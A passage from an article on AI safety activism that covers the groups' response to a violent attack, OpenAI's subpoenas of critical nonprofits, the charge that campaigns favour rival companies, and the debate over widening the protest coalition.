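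Both groups condemned the attack. Elmore told Goldman that the suggestion of a connection had "really smeared" PauseAI US while it was preparing to meet members of Congress. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, said some members were anxious about being associated with the attack. But she thought the attack made nonviolent organising more important, because organising gives people something else to do.

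Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long criticised both groups, argues that constant talk of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young people even if nobody mentions violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thinks it would be wrong to blame violence on these groups simply because they exist, and that ignoring people's concerns can make those people more extreme. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* adds that decades of warnings about climate change have not led to the violence against oil executives that we might expect if Weiss-Blatt were right.

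Neither side can prove much from one attack by a man whose lawyer says he was psychotic. But Weiss-Blatt's argument still gives campaigners a good reason to be careful what they say about individuals, because an angry stranger can act on a message meant for the public.

It is also unclear how much the attack harmed the movement. Nolan cites an NBC News poll from March in which 26 per cent of voters viewed AI positively and 46 per cent negatively. In a Gallup poll, the share of Generation Z who felt angry about AI had risen from 22 to 31 per cent in a year. Both polls came out before the attack and measured attitudes to AI rather than to the protesters.

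News coverage hurt the groups in the short term, since they spent days answering questions about a man they barely knew. Some people online cheered the attacker, but commenters on a violent news story are a poor sample of the public. The July march drew more people than the March one, so the attack did not stop the movement from growing, although it may have kept some people away.

### Criticising a company without attacking people

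Campaigners sometimes have to name the people who make a company's decisions. QuitGPT could hardly criticise Greg Brockman's political donation without mentioning him. But publishing his address, turning up at his home or suggesting that he deserves to be hurt goes beyond criticising his decision and asking for a different one. Campaigners also have good reason to leave junior employees alone, since most of them cannot grant the demand.

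Careless language can cause trouble even when the speaker means no harm. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, hired John Sherman to run its public engagement and parted ways with him little more than two weeks later, after podcast clips surfaced in which he said people ought to respond to the AI race by burning down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the wording and had meant that people would reasonably want to shut AI development down, but many listeners would never have heard that correction.

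### When the company fights back

In 2025, while defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) to several nonprofits that had criticised it. One went to Encode, which was supporting the California safety bill SB 53, and another to The Midas Project, Tyler Johnston's one-person watchdog.

Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said a sheriff's deputy delivered his subpoena at home during dinner. In it, OpenAI asked for his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Johnston said OpenAI wanted to know about every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had spoken to about the company's restructuring.

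OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, defended the subpoenas as a normal part of a lawsuit. He said Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side, so it was reasonable to ask who was funding the group. Both nonprofits denied that Musk was funding them. Kwon's argument is a reasonable defense of the questions about funding, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI needed Encode's messages to legislators about a safety bill.

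The subpoenas brought the critics a lot of publicity. Calvin described his publicly in October, and The Verge and other outlets covered the story. Even Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that it "doesn't seem great". SB 53 had already become law by then. Encode later helped organise "Pacing the Frontier", the open letter that OpenAI endorsed in July 2026.

However, publicity does not pay for lawyers, and a one-person organisation can spend weeks answering a document request. Johnston said insurers then refused to cover his group. The nonprofits that received subpoenas kept speaking out, but other critics may have decided to stay quiet, and news reports would not mention them.

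Activists have used subpoenas too. In November 2025, a member of Stop AI's legal defence team served Altman with one while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre. This made national headlines, but it also meant confronting him personally in front of an audience that had come to hear him talk.

### Whose side are the campaigners on?

As OpenAI's suspicion about Musk suggests, criticising one company can help its competitors. Musk's xAI competes with OpenAI, so a critic who helps his lawsuit may also be helping xAI, whether or not Musk pays for the criticism. QuitGPT has a similar problem because it recommended Anthropic's chatbot, and Anthropic gained customers from the backlash over the Pentagon contract.

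Singling out one company can damage a campaign's credibility even if the campaign is not corrupt. If it says nothing when a favoured rival does what it condemned in the target, people will reasonably conclude that it cares more about which company wins than about the conduct. Campaigners can answer this suspicion by disclosing their funding and applying the same standard to rivals. The Midas Project still received a subpoena, but it had criticised Musk's xAI as well as OpenAI, which made the idea that it worked for Musk much less believable.

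### Should the coalition be broader?

Campaigners can also lose public support by talking about dangers that few people worry about. In a 2025 poll by Seismic, existential risk came last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group. Transformer described the crowd at the March 2026 protest outside Anthropic as mostly men and nearly all white. Some of their signs made little sense to outsiders, such as one demanding a pause "if you aren't CONSISTENTLY CANDID", a reference to the OpenAI board's reason for firing Altman in 2023.

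Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, thinks protests about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres would attract far more people. He believes these problems share a cause, which is that a small group of investors and executives has too much power. Sherman also wants to reach people through the concerns they already have. Akshyae Singh, who trains people to make videos about AI safety, argues that the people most affected by AI have little voice in the field. The same poll found women more than twice as concerned about AI as men, yet few women work in AI safety.

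Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, disagrees. He fears that a movement that campaigns on every issue would drop extinction risk as soon as it had to compromise. He also thinks AI safety advocates' main strengths are their expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular movement could waste both. McCoy replies that Congress will pass some AI legislation anyway, and that the groups that organise will decide what it contains.

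McCoy is probably right about numbers. "Freeze AI Now" had the support of national labor unions and rallies in 50 cities, while the largest march against AI companies in 2026 had about 500 people. But Leicht's fear is also realistic. A company facing five demands can grant the easiest one and announce that it has listened. Stricter age checks might satisfy parents, and moving a data centre might satisfy some residents, but neither change would make a superhuman AI safer.

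A broad coalition can still make a single demand. The organisers of the July 2026 march expected people from 13 groups, all marching for a conditional pause. Unions and parents would have less reason to join that march, because a pause would not stop companies from using the AI they already have. They might more readily support compulsory testing and disclosure before each release, which could reveal risks to children and workers as well as signs that a model is hard to control. People who want a pause would then have to accept a weaker demand to draw a larger crowd.
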